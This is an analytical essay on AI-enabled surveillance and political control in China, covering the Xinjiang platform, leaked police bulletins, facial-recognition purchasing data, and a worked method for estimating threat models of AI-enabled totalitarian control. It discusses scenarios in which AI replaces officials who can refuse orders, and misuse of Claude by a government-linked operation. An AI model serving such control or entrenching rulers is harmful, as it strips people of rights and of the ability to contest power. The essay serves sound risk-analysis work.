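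The app had forms for a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, religious status and activities abroad, and linked all of this to their national identity number. Other data reached the platform automatically from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. The platform also drew on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol purchases. At some checkpoints, equipment collected the codes of people's phones without their knowledge.

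When the platform found something unusual, it sent an official an "investigative mission". For electricity, the process went like this.

1. The platform flags a household that has used more electricity than it treats as normal.
2. The app shows an official the dates and the meter readings.
3. The official finds out why and picks a reason from a menu. The choices include new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation".
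4. The official decides whether the police should investigate in depth.

Officials also had a list of 36 "person types" who needed special attention. Some were linked to violence, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up, but many were defined by ordinary behaviour, such as seldom using their front door, no longer using a smartphone, collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or not joining activities organised by the local government. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype, and prompted officials to question people simply because a relative had a new phone number.

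Former residents described the effects. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in police detention for "disturbing social order". He moved around freely for a week after his release, but then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to a station, where an officer advised him to avoid public places. When he objected that he had been free to go anywhere the week before, the officer replied that they updated the list every day. Another interviewee's husband was sent to a camp shortly after police found WhatsApp on his phone.

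It isn't clear how much of this involved AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to work by simple rules. For example, an official had to investigate if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, a rule that an ordinary database could apply. AI was more likely to be used earlier, when cameras recognised a face or a vehicle. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also used more advanced analysis, and concluded that it might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

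The platform also needed a great deal of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state-owned firms and public institutions to visit people's homes regularly, and they later required officials to stay overnight with Muslim families. One official said that colleagues' eyes were red from supplying the platform with data. The app's score rated the officials rather than residents, so that superiors could see who was falling behind.

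### One week in June 2017

The *China Cables*, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, include internal orders that show what happened to people the platform flagged. The most informative is the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. That week, the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

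| Prefecture | Flagged | Criminally detained | Sent to "education and training" | Share of those flagged who lost their freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | None listed | 11,165 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 | 2,475 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 85 | 737 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 | 1,306 | 58% |
| Total given | 24,412 | 706 | 15,683 | 67% |

The shares are simple divisions of the bulletin's figures, which contain small errors. The four prefectures, for instance, add up to 24,612 people.

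Officials detained about two thirds of the people on the list. They could not, for the time being, detain another 5,508, and excluding those people raises the share to 87 per cent. The higher figure is closer to the account in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, which reported that officials thought almost everyone on the list deserved detention. Officials placed only 3 per cent of the people flagged in criminal detention, which leads towards prosecutors and courts. They sent nearly all the others they detained to the camps, where ICIJ says the authorities held people without charge or trial.

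Kizilsu locked up about a third of the people on its list and Hotan more than nine tenths, so being flagged did not automatically lead to a camp. The lists may have contained different kinds of people. Local officials may also have treated similar people differently, in which case a person's fate depended partly on which office received their name.

The bulletin includes something like a scale. Officials had to match the measure they took to the "weights" of a person's tags, and several tags on one person raised the risk level. The bulletin allowed exceptions for people with standing. Public officials who were found to have broken no rules could clear matters up with their employer and write a guarantee, and students could receive only criticism and "education guidance".

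A second order, Bulletin No. 20 of 29 June 2017, concerns Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app that the authorities associated with extremist videos. The platform found 1,869,310 Uyghur users in Xinjiang over about a year and picked out 40,557 of them, about 2 per cent, who had "harmful tags". Criminal detainees were the largest group in the breakdown, at 26,602, which suggests that the platform was mostly matching the app's users against lists the police already held. Only 32 people were listed as members of terrorist organisations.

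Local authorities had to check the 40,557 people one by one and report within three days. If they could not rule out suspicion, they had to detain the person for "concentrated training", whereas a court would normally have to release someone whose guilt it could not show.

Two other lists needed even less analysis, and a clerk with access to the right records could have compiled either. Bulletin No. 9 (2017) covers 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times. Bulletin No. 2 (2017) covers 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas.

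These documents and the version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined all date from 2017. They show what the authorities did in one region at the height of one campaign, but not whether the platform still works the same way. Human Rights Watch considered Xinjiang's systems unusually intrusive, but found their basic design similar to what police were planning and building in the rest of China.

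### Buying facial recognition after unrest

For the rest of the country, the best quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether local police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the technology works.

"AI-tocracy" measures unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The paper also searches almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software. It finds 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other security bodies.

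The basic calculation compares each prefecture with itself over time:

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + other controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as between a rich city and a poor one, and the quarter effect removes national trends. The remaining number, β, measures how purchases respond to unrest. It is about 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by a fifth of a standard deviation. By the paper's summary figures, that is about 18 more events and 0.7 more police contracts, compared with an average of 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. The response is clear, but it takes a quarter of unusually high unrest to produce one extra contract.

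A third factor, such as rapid growth, could cause both unrest and purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used weather such as thunder and heavy rain, which can affect whether people gather but gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy cameras. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with each other and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect of the unrest predicted by the weather was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

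They used the weather again to test whether the technology reduces unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so a general enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain the result. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also bought more high-resolution cameras, then hired fewer officers and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. That makes it less likely that the purchases were only for show.

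The firms also benefited. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. The paper's title refers to this loop, in which the state buys technology for political control and its purchases improve the technology.

The weakest point is the measure of unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally left local protests alone, and their results hold for events of differing sensitivity. But police who buy facial recognition may also become better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make their prefecture look calmer than it was. The contracts show what police bought but don't record whom they identified with it. The data end in 2020, before today's language models were available.

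MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* summarises the loop as one in which the technology "quells dissent". Beraja and colleagues are more cautious in a footnote to the paper itself, where they say they don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI, at least not yet, and that AI is one component of the country's power to coerce.

### Informants, house calls and bad data

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Communist Party relies more on its organisation and networks of informants than on cameras or software to keep watch on Chinese society.

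The Xinjiang orders support Pei's account of how the work was done. Bulletin No. 14 lists six problems with the platform's output: some people had moved away, some phones were not registered under a real name, some people were using others' identity documents, some dead people's documents were still in use, officials found civil servants and students awkward to deal with, and some people could not be traced at all. The Party committee responded by sending more people. It told local authorities to send police, village organisations, visiting work teams and groups of ten households that watched each other into homes to ask questions. What they learned then went back into the platform.

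Pei's account and the economists' results can both be right, because Pei explains what holds the whole system together, while Beraja and colleagues estimate the effect of adding a little more facial recognition. Their finding about police hiring does suggest that machines replaced some staff, but it covers only police on the payroll, not neighbours who report to the local committee.

Repression can also make surveillance data less informative. Many of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed avoided discussing anything substantive with relatives by phone or on social media. A computer searching their messages for discontent would find little, especially where people were most afraid. The authorities in Xinjiang partly got around this by treating a lack of phone activity as suspicious. The platform flagged phones that had gone "off-grid", and people who had given up their smartphones were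 among the 36 types. Such rules catch dissidents who avoid using their phones, along with people whose phones are broken.

That many false alarms would discredit a police system in a democracy, but they caused few problems for the authorities in Xinjiang because officials could detain people first and examine them later. Bad data therefore protect residents only where officials are held accountable for mistakes.

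### From health codes to language models

In a proven political use of an automated system, officials in Henan province caused the Covid-19 health codes of some bank depositors to turn red in 2022. The depositors had been unable to get their savings out of several rural banks. The codes were meant to track infection risk, and a red one barred its holder from public transport and most public places. The city of Zhengzhou later punished several officials. Liang and Liu (2024) analysed 9,328 posts about the affair on the social network Weibo and found that the public was highly alert to this kind of abuse and that influential users led the criticism.

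Courts have gone furthest in putting AI into official decisions. "Smart court" reforms began in the 2010s to cope with rising caseloads. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes software that can manage cases, help judges draft opinions and even suggest sentences. Luo is concerned that it also makes judges conform. The Supreme People's Court's publishing house now manages Faxin, a language model for the courts that researchers at Tsinghua University helped to build (European Chinese Law Research Hub, *AI for China's Courts*, 2026). Faxin is marketed as a model that "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation".

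That promise shows what the publisher expects courts to want. It is poor evidence of how the model behaves, and no evidence that the model has changed a judge's decision. Testing the model's behavior would require giving it matched cases, some of them politically sensitive, and comparing its answers.

Language models have also been used in intelligence work. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a September disclosure by Anthropic, an American AI company, that it had stopped a suspected China-based operation, aligned with the Chinese government, from misusing its Claude models. The activity went back to December 2025. Anthropic can see what users ask its models to do, so the disclosure is good evidence of the misuse, but who the users were is harder to establish. Also in September, Hong Kong's government announced that it would develop an AI "City Brain", which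 is still only a plan.

In November 2026 a screenshot related to an AI system for watching classrooms at Nanjing University circulated online and set off an intense argument, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026). A screenshot can show that a system exists, or at least that someone designed its screens, but not how well the system recognises boredom or what the university does with the result.

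Some recent writing infers that China uses AI for political control from the claim that it needs to. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that a law that took effect in the summer of 2026 is so broad that only AI could supply the labour to enforce it. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Xinjiang is a counterexample, since the authorities there sent 200,000 officials into people's homes. The state could also enforce the law against a few families to deter the rest, as governments often do with laws they can't apply everywhere.

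These cases rest on very different evidence.

| Case | Main evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang platform, 2017 | App code, internal orders, interviews | Use, and its consequences for named categories of people |
| Henan health codes, 2022 | Public record of the affair | Misuse of an automated system by officials |
| Police facial recognition, 2013–2019 | Contracts, unrest data | Purchase, and a probable effect on unrest |
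| Misuse of Claude, from December 2025 | Disclosure by the developer | Use, with a suspected link to the government |
| Nanjing University classrooms, 2026 | Screenshot and online debate | A system, but not what it does |
| Faxin court model | Marketing text | What the vendor promises |
| Hong Kong "City Brain" | Government announcement | An intention |
| AI enforcement of the Ethnic Unity Law | Essay | A prediction |

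A case can move up the table. The Xinjiang platform was still a promise in March 2016, when its state-owned builder told a press conference that it had a contract for software to predict terrorism. But many such promises are never fulfilled, so counting contracts, press releases and detentions together would make the technology look more capable than anyone has shown it to be.

### Two kinds of blacklist

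Ehmet, another man interviewed by Human Rights Watch, had come out of a camp in 2017. His identity card set off an alarm at checkpoints, and the police told him he could not leave his home area because he was "blacklisted". This list belonged to the police, not the courts, though a reader who knows the popular account would probably take it for social credit. Ehmet had no debt to settle, and his only remedy was to plead with the officers in his village until they let him leave.

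Three of the popular account's five claims fit the Xinjiang platform much better than social credit. The platform seems to have covered everyone in the region, it used cameras and phone data, and it led to punishment for religion and foreign contacts. The other two claims fit less well. People had weighted tags, but there is no sign of one lifelong number. Officials decided whom to detain, though they were under heavy pressure to detain people.

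The popular account can lead people to overlook a system like the one in Xinjiang, because they look for a score with published rules. A man called Nurmuhemmet told Human Rights Watch that people in Xinjiang didn't know which apps or web pages the police considered unlawful. There was no catalogue of points. An outsider who searched for one would have found the schemes in Rongcheng and Meritown, which did far less harm.

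Academic writing has also conflated the two. Monash University's *China's social credit system* describes a 2018 law article in which Yu-Jie Chen, Ching-Fu Lin and Han-Wei Liu warned that the government was preparing a more sweeping version of social credit, with facial recognition and predictive policing. By then, police in Xinjiang already had a working predictive policing platform that was not called social credit, so the article treated an existing police practice as a future part of social credit.

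People who learn that the national score is a myth may also come to doubt accurate reports of Chinese surveillance, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. The risk is greatest when a correction of the myth treats crude technology as reassuring. The rules that Human Rights Watch found in Xinjiang were crude too, but they helped fill the camps because officials were ready to act on them.

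In an October 2026 paper, Sichuan University doctoral candidate Lin Jianxing accepts that the existing schemes are fragmented, according to an IANS report citing the South China Morning Post. Lin warns about what could happen if officials feed people's online and offline activity into models that predict risk. The resulting rating might not change anyone's legal rights on paper, but it could still affect how a hospital, a lender or a benefits office treats them. Because they would have formally lost nothing, they would have nothing obvious to appeal against. Lin is describing a danger, not a system already in use, but the State Council's 2025 plan to bring AI gradually into government services gives officials a reason to try building one.

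## How to calibrate a threat model of AI-enabled control

Lin warns about a system that officials haven't built, so no record or fieldwork can confirm the warning, but evidence about existing systems can still help us judge how seriously to take it. The method is to count the independent sources behind a claim, split the threat into the steps it requires, look at what obstructs each step, and weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed threat. The probabilities in the worked example are illustrative.

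### Five reports or one

In October 2015 a reader could easily have found five articles reporting that China gave every citizen a score. Suppose the reader initially put the odds that this was true at 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent, and that each independent report was three times as likely to appear if the claim was true as if it was false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three.

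| Independent sources behind the five articles | Odds after reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| Two | 9 to 10 | 47% |
| Five | 243 to 10 | 96% |

An article that only copies another doesn't change the odds, because the copier would have published the claim whether or not it was true. The 2015 articles probably went back to one or two sources, so a careful reader would have given the claim a 23 or 47 per cent chance of being true. A reader who counted all five as independent evidence would have been almost certain of a false claim.

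In practice, most copies of a story add a little evidence, because an editor might call a specialist first and drop the story if the specialist doubted it. If that made each of the four copies 1.2 times as likely to appear when the claim was true as when it was false, the probability that the claim is true would rise from 23 to about 38 per cent.

People don't seem to make this adjustment by themselves. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019, *The Illusion of Consensus*) found that participants were as confident in a conclusion from a single source as in one supported by several independent sources. Psychologists in Australia later looked for ways to reduce the effect (UNSW, *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, 2022). According to RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, people gave more weight to a true consensus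 once they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered their evidence independently, but they still gave the false consensus some weight.

A writer on AI risk could therefore note, beside each claim, the earliest source that had direct access to the facts, even when the claim comes from a sceptic. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that AI has not given the Chinese state total control, but they mention in passing a social credit system that "tracks behaviour across domains". Their scepticism about AI doesn't make that phrase better evidence for the popular account.

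One direct check can outweigh many reports. If a national score decided who could buy a train ticket, millions of people would have looked theirs up. Suppose a search for such people is 100 times as likely to find nobody if the score does not exist as if it does. If the search finds nobody, the reader who was 96 per cent confident that the score exists should drop to about 20 per cent, and the reader who was 23 per cent confident should drop to about 0.3 per cent.

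### The links of control

China's lack of a national score doesn't show that a government with better AI couldn't build one. To estimate whether it could, an analyst needs a scenario, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines as an ordered chain of events from a source of danger to a concrete harm. The scenario should include the barriers that might stop the chain. The paper treats an AI model's capabilities as a source of risk, not a measure of it, so a test showing that a model can recognise faces in a crowd covers only a small part of the chain.

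In this scenario, China's central leadership wants, within ten years, to penalise most adults nationwide for ordinary lawful conduct, including criticism of officials. The chain leading to that outcome has six links.

| Link | Evidence that it can work | Evidence that it can fail | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people | National identity numbers; phone and face recognition in Xinjiang | Borrowed documents and unregistered phones | Mostly overcome |
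| Collect data | Cameras, phone data and home visits in Xinjiang | One or two useful credit records per resident in model cities | Technical |
| Share data | Covid-19 health codes | Only 10 to 25 per cent of sectoral blacklist records shared centrally | Institutional |
| Judge the data | Automatic flags in Xinjiang | Courts and clerks decide; false alarms | Technical and institutional |
| Apply penalties | Ticket systems that refuse debtors | Central ban on penalties for low scores | Institutional |
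| Change behaviour | Less unrest where police had bought facial recognition | Continuing protests; residents unaware of their scores | Institutional |

The courts' debtor list already completes this chain for one narrow purpose. Officials have a legal instruction for every step, and most people seem to approve of punishing those who cheat. A penalty for ordinary conduct would lack both the legal instructions and the public approval.

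Agencies withheld data from each other for years, but MERICS describes faster progress during the pandemic. At first each region set its own standards for health codes, and the codes did not work well together. Officials and private companies then quickly learned to integrate them. Rivalry between agencies may therefore be a weak obstacle to data sharing when the leadership treats a matter as urgent.

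The last link is the hardest to assess. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public protest even as digital controls have grown. Heavy surveillance and frequent protest can therefore coexist, but the controls may still have an effect, since the "AI-tocracy" results suggest there might have been even more protests without them.

In Iran, AI cameras identified people but did not make them obey. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) report in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the authorities installed the cameras to detect women breaking the dress code, but many women kept defying it. When millions of people protested in January 2026, the government held on to power through extreme violence.

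### Putting numbers on the chain

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend first estimating the risk without AI, then estimating how much AI adds at each step. In China, the Party could already control people through informants and home visits, so an estimate that attributed all of its control to AI would be too high.

Identification is nearly complete, so the example treats it as certain. If each of the other five links has a 60 per cent chance of holding without better AI, the chance that all five hold is about 8 per cent (0.6⁵).

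Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that AI improves enough to lift all five links together to 0.95. In that case the chain holds with a probability of about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The overall estimate is

0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 0.08 ≈ 0.36, or about 36 per cent.

Averaging each link's chance of holding before multiplying the five together understates the chance that they all hold. The average for each link is 0.74 (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6), and 0.74⁵ is only 22 per cent. The true figure is higher because the links tend to hold or fail together. If AI is good enough to repair one, it has probably repaired the others as well. Touzet and colleagues recommend tracking such connections with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one event changes the chance of another.

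None of these results is precise. Two analysts who disagree moderately, one giving each link 0.4 and the other 0.8, would get 1 per cent and 33 per cent. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a range for each step and use simulation to carry the ranges through to the final figure. They developed the method for cyberattacks and don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through a cascade of effects. The growth of a surveillance state is partly such a risk, so the arithmetic is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

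The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to multiplying the probabilities of stages during the 2016 Republican primaries. The statistician Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the nomination by listing six stages and giving each an even chance. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

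Yudkowsky's main point is that each probability must be conditional on all the earlier links having held. In the Chinese case, a leadership that had forced its agencies to share data would have shown unusual determination, so the later links should be more likely to hold. If the five links had probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, the result would be 26 per cent instead of 8, before any adjustment for better AI.

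He also warns that there may be other routes to the same outcome. In Xinjiang the police used their own platform and didn't need the social credit agencies. Adding two independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each would raise the overall chance from 8 to 25 per cent. But *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which is to list so many routes that a threat looks likely. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each give 65 per cent, even if nobody has evidence for most of them.

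Yudkowsky's critics replied that splitting up a question is not a fallacy in itself. One commenter, who had taken part in a forecasting project, wrote that its best forecasters did it all the time. Splitting seems safe enough if analysts state what each number assumes and give some evidence for each route they add.

### Which obstacles could better AI remove?

The rise from 8 to 36 per cent depends on the assumption that AI would strengthen every link. If AI strengthened only collecting and judging, the two links with large technical obstacles, the total would be about 12 per cent. Most of the disagreement about AI-enabled control in China is therefore about whether AI can overcome institutional obstacles as well as messy data.

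AI can probably overcome much of the messy data. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of street cameras. Somebody usually reviews the footage after a crime, but a model could watch all of it continuously. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, published an essay arguing that AI agents may soon do almost any digital task a person can. That would include copying, matching and chasing records, which China's credit offices never had the staff to do.

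Anastasopoulos and Lian think judgement will remain a problem however good the models become, because dissidents are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten, but it flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the authorities raise the threshold for flagging someone, they miss more of the real threats, and if they lower it, they anger more of the public.

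The arithmetic is right for a fixed error rate, but better AI could reduce the errors. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same search would flag about 100 innocent people, and a police force could question all of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people change their habits to avoid being noticed and that local officials doctor the data, so it is doubtful that any model could reach that level. In Xinjiang, however, false alarms hardly restrained the authorities.

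Better predictions don't remove institutional obstacles, because someone still has to act on them. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for such cases.

Some obstacles come from what officials want. In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Vincent Brussee* (2023), Brussee gives the example of a restaurant that pays all its taxes but has a filthy kitchen. A combined score would put it in the middle, at perhaps 500 out of 1,000, which would be no use to the tax office or the food inspector. A more capable AI model wouldn't give the tax office any more reason to want that score. Brussee doubts that China's leaders would want one score for everything, since it would also make surveillance visible to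 people who pose no threat to the state and might provoke them.

AI could even make public anger a stronger obstacle to control. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't always enforce them. Bullock and colleagues mention Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators made Tesla recall it in 2022, although they could hardly have punished every human driver who did the same. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could bring this "perfect enforcement" to everyone, which would make civil disobedience much harder. Perfect enforcement would also penalise many people who now support the rules because the rules rarely affect them.

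The strongest argument that AI could remove institutional obstacles is that it could replace the people who create them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need human police and officials, who can question orders or refuse them. AI systems that stayed under the rulers' control would not take bribes, build up their own power or object on principle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that automated armies could make coups more likely.

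Replacing officials with AI would change the estimate for China a great deal, because cautious officials did much to limit the city scores. But many of those officials would have a say in whether they were replaced. A central order could overrule them, as one did on health codes. If AI only advised officials, they could still act cautiously.

### Does past failure say anything about future systems?

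Most of the evidence on failed scores comes from before 2023, so it is of little use for predicting what a city could do with AI agents in 2030. It is more useful for understanding obstacles that had little to do with technology, such as officials' fear of protests.

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives only indirect support for treating the two kinds of obstacle differently. It included 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI achieved it in July 2025.

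By contrast, they overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, while a technology that depended on expensive plants had advanced more slowly. A nationwide control system would depend on both AI and slow institutional change.

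In the tournament, a simple rule predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Assuming no change is a reasonable starting point for predicting how Chinese agencies cooperate, but a poor one for predicting what AI can do. The results don't help us choose whom to believe about the distant future, because the people who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not share any particular view of long-term risk.

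### Control through fear

A state might not need most of the chain, because even a false belief in total surveillance can make people censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

The threat model should treat this as a separate route, with its own evidence. Officials would advertise their powers, people would believe them, and people would then avoid doing things they would otherwise have done. There is good evidence for this in Xinjiang, where people avoided serious phone conversations with relatives, but they had seen real detentions. There is much less evidence for social credit, because most of the residents whom reporters and researchers asked had never heard of their city's score, so it couldn't have deterred them.

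A government that relies on fear also gets a misleading picture of the country, because some people pretend to be content. The bluff weakens when people see the system fail or see officials abuse it, as happened in Henan when bank depositors' health codes turned red. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore advise critics to publicise such failures.

That advice could be dangerous if critics overstate it. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, even if it is bad at finding unknown dissidents among millions of people. Someone who heard only that the cameras were a bluff might attend a protest unmasked and be arrested the next day. Warnings that help people inside China need to cover what the systems can do as well as what they can't.

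### Two ways to be wrong

False alarms can distract people from real abuses, as Brussee and Daum argue. They could also end foreign support for Chinese critics of the government. Carrozza and colleagues worry that foreign governments will assume AI has made resistance hopeless and stop backing people who speak out.

Missing a threat could be harder to undo. China spent decades building its system of control, but Carrozza and colleagues point out that other governments can now buy some key components ready-made. Once a country has connected its cameras to its identity database, the network is hard to remove, whoever is in power. They therefore think AI may matter more in countries that are becoming authoritarian than in China itself.

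Analysts can decide whether to act on a possible threat by comparing F, the loss from acting on a threat that isn't real, with M, the loss from ignoring one that is. If acting in time would prevent M, it is worthwhile when the probability that the threat is real is above F ÷ (F + M).

| Action | F | M | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor contracts and regulations | 1 | 100 | 1% |
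| Ban all technology trade with the country | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Monitoring would be justified at an estimate of 8, 12 or 36 per cent. The trade ban would be justified only at 36 per cent, an estimate based on the assumption that AI could overcome the institutional obstacles as well. Anyone who proposes the ban should therefore be able to show evidence for that assumption.

Permanent totalitarian rule, which some AI-risk writers fear, would be about as bad as anything short of extinction, so some people would say that weak evidence of it is enough. Touzet and colleagues warn that analysts who are short of time tend to underestimate unlikely catastrophes. The rule already allows for the severity of the harm, because a larger M lowers the threshold. If M in the second row were 10,000 instead of 100, a trade ban would be justified at 0.5 per cent.

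At that level, however, almost any catastrophe someone could describe would justify almost any measure, including contradictory ones. High stakes are a good reason to investigate whether a threat is real, but not to repeat a claim as fact, since the size of the harm doesn't make a copied report more likely to be true. Touzet and colleagues also warn experts about the availability heuristic, which matters here because few risks have had as much publicity as China's citizen score.

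High stakes also justify attention to the step that would make the outcome catastrophic. For lasting totalitarianism, that step is probably replacing the officials and police who can refuse orders. A points scheme for sorting rubbish is almost irrelevant to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends looking at how far people can still contest decisions and hold those in power to account.

### Signs to watch

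Analysts should decide in advance which observations would change their estimate. Creemers has named some that would change his, including large-scale data sharing with private companies. Analysts can derive others from the links in the threat model.

| Observation | Link | Estimate should |
|---|---|---|
| Police and credit agencies start using one platform | Sharing | Rise |
| Authorities drop the rule that people must review evidence from devices | Judging | Rise |
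| Central rules again allow penalties for low personal scores | Penalties | Rise |
| Software blacklists or detains people without any official's approval | Judging, penalties | Rise sharply |
| Agencies adopt AI agents but still withhold records from each other | Sharing | Fall |
| Courts regularly overturn penalties based on a model's prediction | Penalties | Fall |
| Protests stay as common where police have the newest systems | Behaviour | Fall |

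Some of these signs would be public. Since 2022, China's internet regulator has required major online platforms to register details of their recommendation algorithms and to update those details when the algorithms change. Police systems are much less open, so outsiders would have to rely on contracts, leaks and interviews.

How much an observation should change the estimate depends on how surprising it would otherwise be. In the worked example, the chance that AI would lift every link was 0.4. Suppose police and credit agencies merged their platforms, which was three times as likely if AI was about to lift every link as if it wasn't. The chance would rise from 0.4 to 0.67, and the overall estimate from 36 to about 54 per cent. If five years passed without any such sign, and that was half as likely if AI was lifting the links as if it wasn't, the estimate would fall to about 25 per cent.

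In 2023, Brussee described a system that the market regulator was testing to predict which companies were likely to break the law and how much harm they would do. The regulator was considering using social media discussions of a company and the age of its chief executive. The system is worth following because if officials began to rate individuals in the same way, using what people said online to decide whom to inspect or turn away, they would be doing what Lin warned about.
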